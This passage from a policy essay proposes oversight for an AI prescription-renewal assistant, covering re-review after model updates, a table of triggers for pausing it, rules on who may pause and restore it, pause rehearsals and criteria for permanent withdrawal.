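In the plan that forms part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises "continuous system optimization", including feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Nothing in the plan sends the pilot back to phase one after a major update. The system that finishes phase two could therefore differ considerably from the one that physicians checked in phase one. Michelle Mello of Stanford similarly warns, according to TechTarget, that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it had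 at the start. A simple remedy would be to return any new model to full review for a fixed number of renewals.

### Written triggers for pausing and restoring

People find it hard to switch off a system they rely on, especially when they are busy and the only evidence of a problem is one odd case. Before release, the practices should therefore write down what would trigger switching it off. For the hypothetical assistant, the triggers might include the following:

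| Trigger | Immediate action | Before normal service returns |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe renewal that could have killed someone | Stop renewing that drug in every practice and look for other patients at risk | The developer explains the failure, fixes it and tests the fix on new variants |
| Three unsafe renewals in a quarter's random sample | A second clinician approves every renewal | The developer finds the cause, and the whole assistant passes a fresh test |
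| The supplier changes the model without notice | Send every request to a prescriber | The old version returns, or the new one passes the full test |
| Hospital letters stop arriving for a day | Pause the assistant in the affected practices | Staff file the missing letters and recheck the renewals issued in the gap |

Any prescriber or pharmacist should be able to pause the assistant without asking permission. Restoring it should require the clinical safety officer's signature. This arrangement will cause some unnecessary pauses, each adding a day or two of extra work, but a patient may die if a pause comes too late. The developer loses money during a pause, so it shouldn't be able to restore the service alone.

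A pause works only if the practices can manage without the assistant. About 960 requests a week would go back to prescribers, who would need 48 hours to handle them at three minutes each. Practices that have cut staff since the release may not have those hours, so they should rehearse a pause once or twice a year. Patients would also still need their tablets during a pause. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of most drugs, but not controlled drugs, without a prescriber's approval. The refill can be for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

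The practices should withdraw the assistant permanently if the same trigger goes off a third time after two attempted repairs, because the developer probably doesn't understand the cause. They should also withdraw an assistant that still meets its pass mark if prescribers working with better record systems now make fewer errors without it. To find out, they would have to repeat the audit of ordinary care every year or two, including in practices that never adopted the assistant.
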